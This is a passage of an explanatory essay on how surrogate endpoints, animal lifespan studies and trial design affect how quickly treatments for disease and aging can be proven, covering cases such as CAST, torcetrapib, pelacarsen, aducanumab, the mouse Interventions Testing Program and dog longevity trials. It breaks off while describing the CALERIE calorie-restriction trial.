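Gardasil became available 14 years before researchers showed that HPV vaccination reduces cervical cancer, because the FDA accepted precancerous growths as a surrogate endpoint for the cancer itself. A good surrogate can remove most of the waiting from a trial, but a bad one can lead doctors to prescribe a useless or deadly drug for years.

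Besides changing sooner than the outcome, a surrogate saves time because every participant supplies a reading, while only a few have a heart attack. To detect a change in an average with the same 90% power as before, a trial needs

N = 42 / d²

where N is the total number of participants and d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation of the measurement. A drug that lowers cholesterol by one standard deviation needs 42 people, while one that cuts heart attacks by a fifth needs 844 heart attacks.

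In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, Fleming and DeMets (1996) described how a lab measurement can mislead when it stands in for the outcome patients care about. The measurement may accompany a disease without causing it. Infection raises the white-cell count, for example, but lowering the count would not cure the infection. A drug may also have effects that the measurement doesn't capture. Even when the measurement reflects a real cause, the drug may change it too little, or only after the damage is done.

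### Better readings, more deaths

In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-rhythm drugs to many people who had survived a heart attack. Survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives. It compared the drugs with placebo only in patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment, so the drugs had already worked on the surrogate measure, the extra beats, before the comparison began. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (Echt et al., 1991). The extra beats were probably more a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death, and the drugs could trigger fatal rhythms.

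Pfizer's torcetrapib raised HDL, often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. Barter and colleagues (2007) tested it in 15,067 people at high risk, all of whom also took a statin. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%. Both changes should have helped, but cardiovascular events were 25% more common on torcetrapib, and 93 people taking it died, compared with 59 in the control group. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006.

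Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and levels of the hormone aldosterone, which may explain the harm. But side effects do not explain why a similar drug, evacetrapib, also failed. Lincoff and colleagues (2017) found that evacetrapib more than doubled HDL and lowered LDL by 31% but did not reduce cardiovascular events among about 12,000 patients. HDL itself probably does not protect people.

### How statisticians check a surrogate

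In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard. The treatment must change the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The surrogate must also account for the treatment's whole effect:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

With a valid surrogate, once a doctor knows a patient's reading, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve the forecast of the outcome. The count of extra heartbeats failed this condition badly in CAST. Of two patients with equally few extra beats, the one taking a study drug was more likely to die.

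A single trial can rarely confirm Prentice's last condition. If the trial is too small to detect the part of the effect that bypasses the surrogate, the surrogate will seem to explain everything. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) therefore compared results across many trials. Each trial supplies one point, with the drug's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. Statisticians then fit a line:

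ln(hazard ratio) = a + b × (effect on the surrogate)

With a good surrogate, the points lie close to the line, and a drug that doesn't change the surrogate doesn't change the outcome either. The usual measure of fit is r², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line explains. If r² were 1, a drug's effect on the surrogate would exactly predict its effect on the outcome in every trial.

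Passing this test is much harder than showing a correlation among patients. People with high HDL have fewer heart attacks, but the drugs that raised HDL most did not reliably prevent them. The test also requires many completed trials, because each trial supplies only one data point, however many patients it enrolled.

### Surrogates that worked

In HIV, the amount of virus in the blood (viral load) proved a more useful stand-in than the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. In the Concorde trial (1994), starting the drug AZT early raised patients' CD4 counts, but these patients lived no longer than those who started it later. Murray and colleagues (1999) describe pooled trial data that linked larger and longer-lasting falls in viral load to a lower risk of AIDS and death. By then the FDA had begun to accept viral load as the basis for full approval, so companies could gather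 the evidence needed to approve a new HIV drug in about a year.

LDL cholesterol has the broadest support as a stand-in for patient outcomes. Silverman and colleagues (2016) combined 49 trials with 312,175 participants. For each millimole per liter (39 mg/dL) that treatment lowered LDL, major vascular events fell by 23% with statins and by 25% with other treatments that help the liver clear LDL. Such similar results from different treatments are good evidence that LDL itself matters. Evolocumab has since reduced events in people with no previous heart attack or stroke who were already on intensive treatment, according to the American College of Cardiology's *VESALIUS-CV* (2025). However, evacetrapib lowered LDL by a different route and did not help patients, so a drop in LDL does not guarantee a benefit.

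Bone density took longer to gain acceptance, partly because sodium fluoride produced bone that was dense but weak. Riggs and colleagues (1990) found that fluoride raised women's spine density by 35%, but fractures outside the spine became about three times as common. In 2013, researchers in the SABRE project began gathering data from old osteoporosis trials to find out whether density was reliable for other drugs. Black and colleagues (2020) analyzed 23 of these trials, with 91,779 participants, and calculated how much hip density would have to rise to make a reduction in fractures almost certain.

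| Type of fracture | Variation explained by hip density (r²) | Gain over placebo needed after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Spine | 0.73 | 1.4% |
| Other than spine | 0.53 | 2.1% |
| Hip | 0.41 | 3.2% |

The surrogate is weakest for hip fractures, the most dangerous kind. The FDA accepted it in December 2025, 12 years after the project began. Teslo blames the delay on trial data scattered among companies, weak funding for work that benefits every competitor, and a slow, opaque approval process. Most of the women had already been followed for fractures before the project started, so the time fractures take to occur explains little of the delay.

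Trials can now show a bone drug's benefit in two years instead of three to five, but that is still twice the one year Amodei allows. A smaller, shorter trial could also miss a harm such as the strokes linked to odanacatib.

### Pelacarsen lowered its target but prevented nothing

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a fatty particle similar to LDL. HealthDay (2026) reports that genes determine about 90% of a person's Lp(a) and that roughly one person in five has a high level. People with the highest levels are two to four times as likely to have a heart attack as those with the lowest, according to CNN's *Experimental drug fails to reduce heart risks despite lowering harmful cholesterol*.

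The case for lowering Lp(a) was stronger than the old case for raising HDL. According to *Five Trials, Five Different Questions*, a 2026 review, genetic studies had consistently suggested that Lp(a) causes heart disease. Like the comparisons for *PCSK9* and LDL, these studies used Mendelian randomization, a method named for the largely random way people inherit genes.

Novartis's pelacarsen blocks the liver's production of Lp(a). In a 286-patient trial of several doses, published in 2020, the drug cut Lp(a) by up to 80% (HCPLive, 2026). The large trial that followed, Lp(a)HORIZON, enrolled 8,323 people with high Lp(a) who had already had a heart attack or stroke or had diseased arteries in their legs. Half injected pelacarsen every month, and half injected a placebo. According to *RNA-Based Therapies for Lipoprotein(a) Reduction*, the trial was to continue until about 993 participants had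 a cardiovascular event. By the formula for event-driven trials, that many events give a 90% chance of detecting a reduction of about 19% in the rate of these events.

The researchers presented the full results on 7 November 2026. The trial lasted seven years, but people joined at different times, so the median follow-up was 4.7 years. HealthDay's *AHA* (2026) gives the main figures from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

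| | Pelacarsen | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,157 | 4,165 |
| Lp(a) after 12 months (nmol/L) | 64.4 | 233.4 |
| Heart attack, stroke, urgent artery procedure or cardiovascular death | 12.3% | 12.1% |
| Same, among people who started with Lp(a) of at least 90 mg/dL | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Serious adverse events | 37.3% | 41.1% |

These percentages imply about 511 events on pelacarsen and 504 on placebo, and a hazard ratio of roughly 1.02. With that many events, the true hazard ratio could plausibly be from 0.90 to 1.15, so the trial is good evidence against a benefit much larger than 10%. Steven Nissen, the study's senior author, told CNN, "It wasn't a near miss." He said that experts had uniformly expected success, and an AI forecast had predicted it too. Novartis has abandoned the drug.

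A separate analysis in *NEJM Evidence*, reported in BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026), found 380 events on pelacarsen and 434 on placebo. These numbers look better for pelacarsen, but they are not the trial's main result. Among people who took their treatment without interruption, the same analysis found events in 11% on pelacarsen and 10.1% on placebo.

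Defenders of the theory can argue that pelacarsen did not lower Lp(a) enough. In *What's on the HORIZON with Lp(a)*, a lecture given before the results, Blaha (2026) cited estimates that preventing a fifth of cardiovascular events would require lowering Lp(a) by 66 to 90 mg/dL. Another estimate, reported by epocrates, was about 50 mg/dL for five years, with a range from 27 to 138. Pelacarsen lowered it by 169 nmol/L, very roughly 68 mg/dL, which is near the bottom of Blaha's range. But people who started with higher levels, and so had more Lp(a) to lose, did no better.

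Many participants also stopped treatment early, 35.1% on pelacarsen and 18.3% on placebo, according to BioSpace. This could hide a small benefit but probably not a large one. If pelacarsen had prevented 20% of events in people who kept taking it, the overall reduction would have been about 13% even if everyone who quit had stopped on the first day. That is more than the results plausibly allow.

The most convincing defense concerns timing, because the participants in HORIZON started treatment after their arteries were already diseased. *Lipoprotein(a) After Myocardial Infarction* treats the effect of lowering Lp(a) at that stage as a separate question, which genetic studies of lifelong differences had left open. Lp(a) may help to start the disease without doing much to drive later heart attacks, or the benefit may take longer than five years to appear. Harlan Krumholz, a cardiologist at Yale,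 made a simpler point in HealthDay, that strong evidence that two things occur together does not prove that one causes the other. HORIZON's results cannot show which of these explanations is right.

Trials of two drugs that lower Lp(a) further may help. BioSpace expects first results for Amgen's olpasiran in early 2028 and for Eli Lilly's lepodisiran in March 2029. After HORIZON, analysts at Leerink Partners cut their estimate of olpasiran's chance of success from 50% to 20%.

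Researchers knew in 2020 that pelacarsen lowered Lp(a), but they didn't learn until September 2026 that it failed to help patients. If regulators had accepted Lp(a) as a surrogate, doctors could have spent much of that time prescribing a monthly injection with no apparent benefit.

### Approving a drug first and confirming it later

US regulators can act on a surrogate before anyone has fully validated it. They created accelerated approval in 1992, largely in response to AIDS. It works as follows:

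1. A company tests a drug for a serious disease and shows an advantage over existing treatments.
2. The FDA decides whether the drug's effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.
3. If it is, the FDA approves the drug, and doctors can prescribe it while the company completes a confirmatory trial.
4. The FDA then grants full approval or, if the trial fails or never finishes, can withdraw the drug.

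In cancer, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumors shrink, and the first trial often has no control group. Imatinib reached patients this way. Easier endpoints may also attract investment. The 2015 study that Teslo cites found that blood cancers drew 112% more private research investment than solid tumors. About 92% of blood cancer approvals relied on short-term surrogates, compared with about half of solid tumor approvals.

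Across trials, a treatment's effect on most cancer surrogates seems to predict its effect on survival poorly. Prasad and colleagues (2015) collected 65 published correlations between the two effects and rated 34 of them low.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 cancer approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer life or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, companies or the agency had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still pending. More approvals were converted than had shown these benefits because the FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation, usually the time before a tumor grows or the patient dies.

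More than 43% of the drugs probably work. Patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which makes a difference in survival harder to detect. But some of the unproven drugs might not have passed a better trial.

Liu and colleagues also found that over the decade to 2023, the typical time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the typical time to full approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. Patients may therefore get a promising drug years earlier but still wait years to learn whether it was worth taking.

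### Aducanumab and the 2022 reforms

The most disputed accelerated approval was for aducanumab, a Biogen antibody that removes amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Biogen stopped two large, identical trials in March 2019 because it expected them to fail, based on an early analysis. In the complete data, patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial, but no more slowly in the other. In November 2020, none of the FDA's 11 outside advisers would accept the favorable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked.

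The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, using amyloid as a surrogate. Yet the drug had reduced amyloid in both trials, including the one in which patients did not benefit. Ackley and colleagues (2021) compared 14 trials of amyloid drugs and found no clear link between how much amyloid a drug removed and how well patients could think. The FDA gave Biogen about nine years to confirm the benefit. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024, citing its priorities, and ended the confirmatory trial before it had shown whether the drug helped patients.

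Amyloid later looked like a better surrogate than the aducanumab trials had suggested. Van Dyck and colleagues (2023) found that lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval six months later. It could confirm the benefit quickly because the large trial had already finished.

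In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that companies start the confirmatory trial before a drug is approved. Companies must also report on the trial's progress about every six months. The same law created a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs, which could take years. For example, the FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the agency didn't withdraw it until 2023.

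The new powers have already affected decisions. In March 2024, the FDA turned down Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab because too few patients had joined its confirmatory trials. European regulators approved the drug five months later, so the rule can also delay patients' access to drugs. The FDA first used the faster withdrawal procedure in February 2024, for the myeloma drug Pepaxto, but its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States. It is too soon to tell whether the law has improved the share of drugs that prove beneficial, since confirmation typically takes more than three years.

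### Could AI find better surrogates?

Teslo expects AI to help by identifying promising markers, analyzing data from many trials together, and modeling how a change in a marker leads to a change in health. Some of this could happen quickly, because researchers could check new markers, as they could new organoids, against stored samples from patients whose outcomes are already known. If companies had shared their data from the start and the FDA had reviewed the results promptly, the work on bone density might have taken a year or two instead of 12.

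AI could also combine several measurements, which might catch some harms that a single surrogate misses. For example, a forecast based only on torcetrapib's effect on cholesterol would have been optimistic, and including its effects on blood pressure and aldosterone would have made the forecast less so.

AI can search through more markers, but it can only test them against the trials that have been completed. Suppose an AI compares 1,000 useless markers with the results of ten trials. About five of them will have an r² of at least 0.64 by chance, nearly as high as the r² for hip density as a predictor of spinal fractures. Only results from other trials can show which markers were flukes. Knowledge of biology would help rule some of them out, but Lp(a) had a plausible mechanism and strong genetic support, and lowering it did not help the patients in HORIZON.

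A surrogate proven with one kind of drug may also mislead with another. Lower LDL correctly predicted that several treatments that help the liver clear it would benefit patients, but wrongly predicted the same for evacetrapib. If powerful AI invents treatments that act in entirely new ways, past trials will provide less guidance about them than about improved statins.

Old records cannot validate a surrogate, or a laboratory model, if no treatment has ever changed the outcome it is meant to predict. No treatment has yet prevented Alzheimer's or slowed human aging, so old records cannot validate surrogates for either, including biological-age clocks. If an AI-designed drug succeeded in a long trial with a clinical endpoint, later drugs of the same kind might only need to be tested against the surrogate, but the surrogate would not shorten the wait for the first drug.

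## How fast can mice and dogs show that a treatment extends life?

In short-lived animals, researchers can test an aging treatment by counting deaths instead of relying on a surrogate measure. Lifespan is the firmest test because death is unambiguous and reflects the state of the whole body. A drug may strengthen an old animal's heart while damaging its kidneys, but if treated animals outlive untreated ones, the benefits have outweighed the harms. Such a study lasts about as long as the animals live, so its length depends largely on the species chosen.

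| Animal | Typical lifespan | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About a month | Screening thousands of treatments | Lacks many mammalian organs and hormones |
| Turquoise killifish | 4–6 months | Quick tests in an animal with a backbone | Few drug results to compare with those in mammals |
| Mouse | 28–30 months | Tests in a whole mammal | Usually dies of cancer |
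| Dog | Roughly 7–15 years, depending on size | Tests in an animal that shares people's homes and many of their diseases | Trials take years, and owners often choose the time of death |
| Rhesus monkey | About 25 years | Tests in a close relative of humans | One study can take decades |

The worm figure comes from the Lifespan Research Institute. The mouse figure is for the most common laboratory strain and comes from *A Standardized Protocol for Mouse Longevity Studies in Preclinical Drug Development*. The other figures are approximate.

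*Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) describes a proposal to test a million treatments on worms in a few years for less than $5 million. But the paper says there is too little data to estimate how often a drug that works in worms will work in mice. ScienceBlog reports an analysis that found a correlation of only 0.28 between results in simple animals and in mammals, too weak to distinguish from chance.

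Lifespan studies in monkeys can take decades and still give no clear answer. From 1987 to 2017, two American teams tested whether eating less extends the lives of rhesus monkeys. One found that it did and the other found that it didn't, probably because their comparison groups had different diets and body weights.

### The Interventions Testing Program

Most of the reliable evidence comes from mice, and much of it from the Interventions Testing Program (ITP), which the US National Institute on Aging funds. Many laboratories use inbred mice that are almost genetically identical, so a drug that extends their lives may only be correcting a weakness of that strain. The ITP instead crosses four strains, so every mouse is genetically unique. Laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas run the same experiment at the same time, with both sexes, and publish the results whether or not the drug works.

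The program uses large groups of mice. *Genetically heterogeneous mice exhibit a female survival advantage* analyzed 3,690 untreated mice from six yearly rounds, or about 100 of each sex at each laboratory per round. Treated groups are usually about half that size. According to Austad and colleagues, these group sizes give the program an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, even if one laboratory produces no data.

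Anyone can propose a treatment in the program's annual call. One proposal was canagliflozin, a diabetes drug. According to *Canagliflozin extends life span in genetically heterogeneous male but not female mice*, the laboratories bred the mice in 2016 and began giving them the drug at seven months of age. The results came out in 2020, about five years after the proposal.

### Rapamycin and the drugs that followed

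Rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, blocks a protein that helps cells adjust their growth to the supply of nutrients. The ITP meant to give it to younger mice, but preparing a form that would survive in food took so long that the mice were already 20 months old. According to *Rapamycin‐mediated mouse lifespan extension*, the program reported in 2009 that the drug still extended life in both sexes. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males, and *Nutrient-Response Pathways in Healthspan and Lifespan Regulation* gives the same figures for the increase in maximum lifespan.

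Fourteen drugs or combinations have extended life in ITP studies, but nine did so only in males. Rapamycin with acarbose, a diabetes drug that slows the digestion of starch, produced the program's largest gain, 29% in males. *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* reports that about a quarter of the 62 drugs tested had a positive effect. Nicotinamide riboside, a popular supplement, did not extend life in either sex, according to *17‐a‐estradiol late in life extends lifespan in aging UM‐HET3 male mice*.

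The largest recent gain comes from outside the program. Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues at a Max Planck institute in Cologne gave mice rapamycin together with trametinib, a melanoma drug, starting at six months of age (*The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan*, 2025). Each group had about 100 females and 120 males. The table compares their results with the ITP's, including those for the amino acid glycine (*Glycine supplementation extends lifespan of male and female mice*).

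| Treatment | Gain in median lifespan, females | Gain in median lifespan, males |
|---|---|---|
| Glycine (ITP) | 4% | 6% |
| Rapamycin, largest gain (ITP) | 26% | 23% |
| Trametinib (Cologne) | 7.2% | 10.2% |
| Rapamycin in alternate weeks (Cologne) | 17.4% | 16.6% |
| Rapamycin and trametinib (Cologne) | 34.9% | 27.4% |

More mice would not have produced this result much sooner. In the Cologne males, rapamycin alone had a hazard ratio of 0.46. By the formula for event-driven trials, detecting an effect that large takes only about 70 deaths, and the comparison included 241 mice. With thousands of mice, the researchers could have collected 70 deaths in middle age, but those would have shown only that the drug prevents early deaths. They had to wait for the mice to grow old to learn whether the drug helps old mice live longer.

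Living longer does not prove that a mouse aged more slowly. About 80% of ITP mice die of cancer, which doctors treat with trametinib and relatives of rapamycin. If the drugs only prevented tumors, they would do less for people, who die of many other things. But other organs also seem to benefit. In mice examined at 22 months, nine of ten age-related changes were less common with rapamycin, and the difference was statistically clear for five, including changes in the heart and tendons.

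The combination reduced inflammation and liver tumors, but it did not help the mice run longer on a treadmill or improve their coordination. Like mice on rapamycin alone, they had high blood sugar, fatty livers and damaged testicles. Another laboratory still needs to repeat the experiment.

### Why short-lived controls inflate the gains

A percentage gain in lifespan depends on how long the untreated animals live. An extra 80 days is a 10% gain if the controls live 800 days, but 13.3% if they live 600 (Peto et al., 2025, *The rodent aging interventions database (RAID)*). Short-lived controls may also have an illness or poor living conditions that the treatment happens to counteract. In that case, the treatment may do nothing for healthy animals.

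Experiments with metformin, the most widely used diabetes drug, show how large the distortion can be. *Metformin in obesity, cancer and aging* lists two that gave the same dose to females of the same mouse strain. In one, the controls lived an average of 388 days and metformin extended life by 37.9%. In the other, the controls lived 559 days and metformin extended life by 4.1%. The treated mice in the first experiment died sooner, on average, than the untreated mice in the second.

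Short-lived controls are a common problem in mouse lifespan studies. *A Reassessment of Genes Modulating Aging in Mice* analyzed 54 studies and found larger lifespan gains in those with shorter-lived controls. *On standardization of controls in lifespan studies* found that median lifespans for untreated males of one popular strain ranged from 800 to 970 days. In most of the well-known successes it examined, the treated mice did not outlive the longest-lived controls from other studies, though rapamycin was an exception.

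### Do existing drugs extend rats' lives by 25 to 50%?

Amodei supports his forecast of a 150-year human lifespan partly by saying that existing drugs raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% "with limited ill effects". The rat evidence is poor. In Peto et al.'s database of mouse and rat studies published up to October 2022, the largest gain was 870 days of maximum lifespan, in rats fed C60, a ball-shaped carbon molecule, in olive oil. That 2012 study had only six rats per group, and nobody has replicated it. Grohn and colleagues (2021) found that C60 in olive oil did not extend life in mice. The database's smallest gain in average lifespan, 18 days from metformin, was also in rats.

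Amodei's claim fits mice better. When he wrote in 2024, the best drug combination in the ITP, rapamycin with acarbose, had raised females' maximum lifespan by 218 days, or roughly 20%. The Cologne combination, published seven months later, raised maximum lifespan by 32.4% in females and 26.1% in males. Those gains are within his range, although it is unclear whether the side effects are limited. Gains above 40% have come from mutations such as the one in Ames dwarf mice, which lack growth hormone. Even a 50% gain from a drug would be half what Amodei predicts for people.

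### Two drug trials in pet dogs

Pet dogs live with people, receive medical care and develop cancer, heart disease and dementia as they age, so they provide a more realistic test of a drug than caged mice do. The university-led Dog Aging Project is testing rapamycin in a trial called TRIAD. *Canine Cognition Assessments in the Test of Rapamycin in Aging Dogs (TRIAD)* (Holland, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial's main aim as learning whether the drug extends life. Loyal, a company in San Francisco, is testing its own drug, LOY-002, in a trial called STAY. Both trials compare their drug with a placebo, and neither has reported results on lifespan.

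| | TRIAD | STAY |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Rapamycin once a week for a year | LOY-002 once a day |
| Dogs | Healthy, middle-aged, 20–55 kg | At least 10 years old, over 14 pounds (6.4 kg) |
| Planned number | 580 | 1,300 |
| Enrolled | 158 as of 2025 | 1,300 |
| Follow-up | 3 years | 4 years |
| Main outcome | Lifespan | Lifespan and health |

TRIAD's designers want an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change in dogs' lifespan. Urban Dog's *Dogs Wanted for The Dog Aging Project’s TRIAD Program* reports that enrollment began in 2021. Researchers hope to complete enrollment by the end of 2026 and the trial by 2029. That looks optimistic, because at about 40 dogs a year, the average pace up to 2025, finding the remaining dogs would take another decade. Most of TRIAD's delay so far is therefore due to recruitment, which better funding and more clinics could speed up, rather than to the rate at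 which dogs age. The trial's schedule comes from the Dog Aging Project's *Inside TRIAD*, its enrollment from *Bench to bedside*, and its enrollment target from Texas A&M, which helps run the trial.

STAY recruited faster. Loyal says 70 veterinary clinics are taking part. The first dog received a dose in December 2023, so a four-year trial should finish around the end of 2027 or somewhat later.

### A "reasonable expectation of effectiveness"

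Loyal could start selling LOY-002 before STAY ends, because US law allows conditional approval of some animal drugs. Loyal's *What is FDA conditional approval* explains that the company must meet the full standards for safety and manufacturing but needs to show only a "reasonable expectation of effectiveness", which shorter studies can provide. It can then sell the drug for up to five years while it gathers full proof of effectiveness, according to Sacra's *Loyal's Conditional FDA Approval Risk*. Accelerated approval for human drugs works similarly.

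In February 2025, the FDA accepted Loyal's case that LOY-002 is likely to be effective. In January 2026, Loyal (2026) announced that the agency had also accepted its safety data, which Veterinary33 says included results from more than 400 dogs taking the drug in STAY. Only the manufacturing review remained. Audacy's *Daily pill could add healthy years to senior dogs’ lives* put approval in late 2026 at the earliest, but VegOut reported that Loyal expected to complete the manufacturing section in 2027.

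An earlier Loyal drug, LOY-001, met the standard without evidence that treated dogs lived longer. It lowers IGF-1, a growth hormone signal that is higher in large dogs, which also die younger than small ones. In 2023 the FDA accepted evidence that LOY-001 lowered IGF-1 and improved how well dogs functioned, according to Vet Candy's *What to know about anti-aging medication in development that could help dogs* (2023). Loyal supplemented those experiments with an observational study of 451 dogs, and preparing the case took more than four years.

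IGF-1 is thus a surrogate, and possibly an unreliable one. Ames dwarf mice lost their extra lifespan when researchers gave them growth hormone for six weeks early in life. If large dogs' short lives are also partly determined in puppyhood, lowering IGF-1 in adult dogs may extend their lives less than the comparison with small breeds suggests.

### How long an AI-designed treatment would take

Once an AI-designed aging treatment passes the short toxicity tests, a lifespan study would take about three years if it starts with young mice, or about one year if it starts with old mice. In *Longitudinal fragility phenotyping contributes to the prediction of lifespan and age-associated morbidity*, mice of a common strain entered the study at about 24 months of age, and 90% had died by 34.7 months. A dog trial like STAY would take about five years, assuming one year to enroll the dogs and four to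 follow them.

| Plan | Old-mouse result | Young-mouse result | Dog result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young mice, then old mice, then dogs | Year 4 | Year 3 | Year 9 |
| Both mouse studies together, then dogs | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 8 |
| Both mouse studies together, dogs after the old-mouse result | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 6 |

Starting treatment in old mice gives the first result two years sooner, if the laboratory already has old mice. It also better resembles how people would first use such a drug, since many would be middle-aged or older. Austad and colleagues report that rapamycin gives essentially its full benefit when treatment starts in midlife. Most of the ITP's other successful drugs also work when mice start them at 16 to 20 months.

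But a study in old mice cannot detect a treatment that works only early in life, or harm that takes two years to develop. It also excludes mice that died young, which the drug might have saved. A study that starts with young mice can miss dangers specific to old age. Canagliflozin did not significantly change the lifespan of female mice that took it throughout adult life, but it shortened the lives of those that started at 16 months. A developer therefore needs both studies, though the dog trial can start before the young-mouse study ends.

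AI might shorten the mouse stage further by predicting lifespan from blood. Badenoch and colleagues trained a model on 1,051 chemical measurements from 12-month-old mice that had spent eight months on a life-extending drug or diet. They left each of five treatments out of the training data in turn and used the model to predict its effect. In males, it correctly predicted longer life all five times. Austad and colleagues think tests of this general kind could be four times faster than lifespan studies and cost a twentieth as much.

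The researchers have not yet shown that the model can rule out drugs that don't work, and its results in females give reason to doubt that it can. When trained on males, it predicted that canagliflozin and 17α-estradiol, a form of estrogen, would extend females' lives, but neither drug does so in female mice.

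## How soon could we know that human aging has been slowed or stopped?

Researchers can follow a group of mice until nearly all have died. The same study in people would take decades, but a trial can end sooner if it measures how quickly the risk of death rises. In adults that risk doubles about every eight years, a pattern named after Benjamin Gompertz, the British actuary who described it in 1825. If a treatment stopped aging, the risk would stop rising.

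### Counting deaths

Suppose everyone in a trial is 70, and 2% of people that age die each year. After t years, the untreated group's yearly death rate will be

2% × 2^(t/8)

The untreated group's death rate rises to 2.4% at age 72, 3.1% at 75 and 4.8% at 80. If the treatment stops aging completely from the first day, the treated group's rate stays at 2%. Its average death rate will then be 8% lower than the untreated group's over two years, 20% lower over five and 37% lower over ten. The reduction in the number of deaths is slightly smaller over the longer periods, at 19% over five years and 33% over ten, because more of the untreated people have already died, leaving fewer at risk.

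By the formula for event-driven trials, a two-year trial needs about 5,400 deaths to detect the difference. Only 4% of the participants will die in that time, so the trial needs about 130,000 people. A five-year trial needs about 830 deaths and 8,000 people. Longer trials need fewer people because more participants die and the gap between the groups widens. Doubling the length cuts the number of people needed to roughly an eighth.

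The table compares this with a treatment that halves the speed of aging, so that the death rate doubles every 16 years, and with one that makes the body eight years younger, after which it ages normally.

| | Aging stops | Aging at half speed | Eight years younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed for a 1-year trial | 1.1 million | 4.3 million | 5,700 |
| 2-year trial | 130,000 | 510,000 | 2,700 |
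| 5-year trial | 8,000 | 29,000 | 1,000 |
| 10-year trial | 900 | 3,000 | 400 |
| Average years left at 70 (untreated: 16) | 50 | 22 | 22 |

These figures assume that everyone joins on the same day, half receive the treatment, nobody stops taking it, and the researchers want a 90% chance of detecting the effect. Volunteers tend to be healthier than average, so a real trial would probably need more people. With a statistical test that gave more weight to later deaths, a trial would need about a quarter fewer people.

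Reversing aging can be verified much sooner than slowing it. Halving the speed of aging at 70 and making the body eight years younger both add about six years of life. But reversal halves the death rate at once, which a one-year trial of several thousand people could show. Stopping aging adds far more, 34 years, but the effect would be barely detectable in a trial that short.

A trial could be smaller if its volunteers were older. Under Gompertz's law, the death rate at 86 would be 8%, and a two-year trial of a treatment that stopped aging would need about 35,000 people, fewer than Pfizer enrolled in its COVID vaccine trial. But the treatment might not work as well in people that old, and Gompertz's law becomes less reliable at the highest ages.

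Teslo calls aging the extreme case of a slow endpoint and expects that proving an effect on mortality would require following large numbers of people for decades. That is too pessimistic for a very strong treatment but closer to the truth for a weak one. If a drug slowed aging by 10%, even a ten-year trial would need about 65,000 people.

A successful one-year trial wouldn't show whether the effect lasts. It could fade, or the treated people might age faster afterward. As with mice, fewer deaths alone wouldn't prove that anyone had become younger, so researchers would also want to see deaths from unrelated causes fall together.

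### What biological-age clocks measure

A clock that tracked aging accurately would make most of this waiting unnecessary. Most biological-age clocks use DNA methylation, small chemical tags on DNA whose pattern changes with age. A laboratory measures what share of the DNA in a blood sample carries a tag at each of many sites, and a computer combines the results:

clock reading = constant + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

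Each m is the share tagged at one site, and each w is a weight. Researchers choose the weights by fitting the formula to data from people whose age or health they already know.

Early clocks, such as the one Steve Horvath published in 2013, estimate a person's calendar age. A perfect version of such a clock would be useless in a trial, because it would read 70 for every 70-year-old, healthy or dying. Later clocks are designed to measure health instead. *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging* (Waziry, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes three of them.

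| Clock | What its makers fitted it to | Main data |
|---|---|---|
| PhenoAge | Risk of death, using nine blood chemistry markers | 9,926 US adults, with 23 years of follow-up |
| GrimAge | Risk of death, using eight blood proteins and smoking history | 2,356 adults in the Framingham heart study |
| DunedinPACE | Speed of decline in 19 measures of health | 817 New Zealanders examined four times between ages 26 and 45 |

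PhenoAge and GrimAge give an age in years. DunedinPACE gives a speed, where 1 means one year of biological aging per calendar year.

All three predict illness and death, but they may not show whether a treatment works. GrimAge partly reflects the traces that smoking leaves on DNA in the blood. A drug that erased those traces would improve a smoker's GrimAge reading without repairing their lungs. Similarly, pelacarsen lowered Lp(a), which predicts heart attacks, but didn't prevent them. GrimAge could also miss a real benefit, because a drug could strengthen the heart and prolong life without changing the DNA of blood cells.

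### Two years of eating less

The best-known randomized test of these clocks comes from CALERIE, a trial of calorie restriction, which extends life in several species. The researchers assigned 145 healthy adults without obesity to eat 25% less for two years and 75 to eat as they liked. The participants were 38 years old on average. The diet group cut their calories by about 12%.

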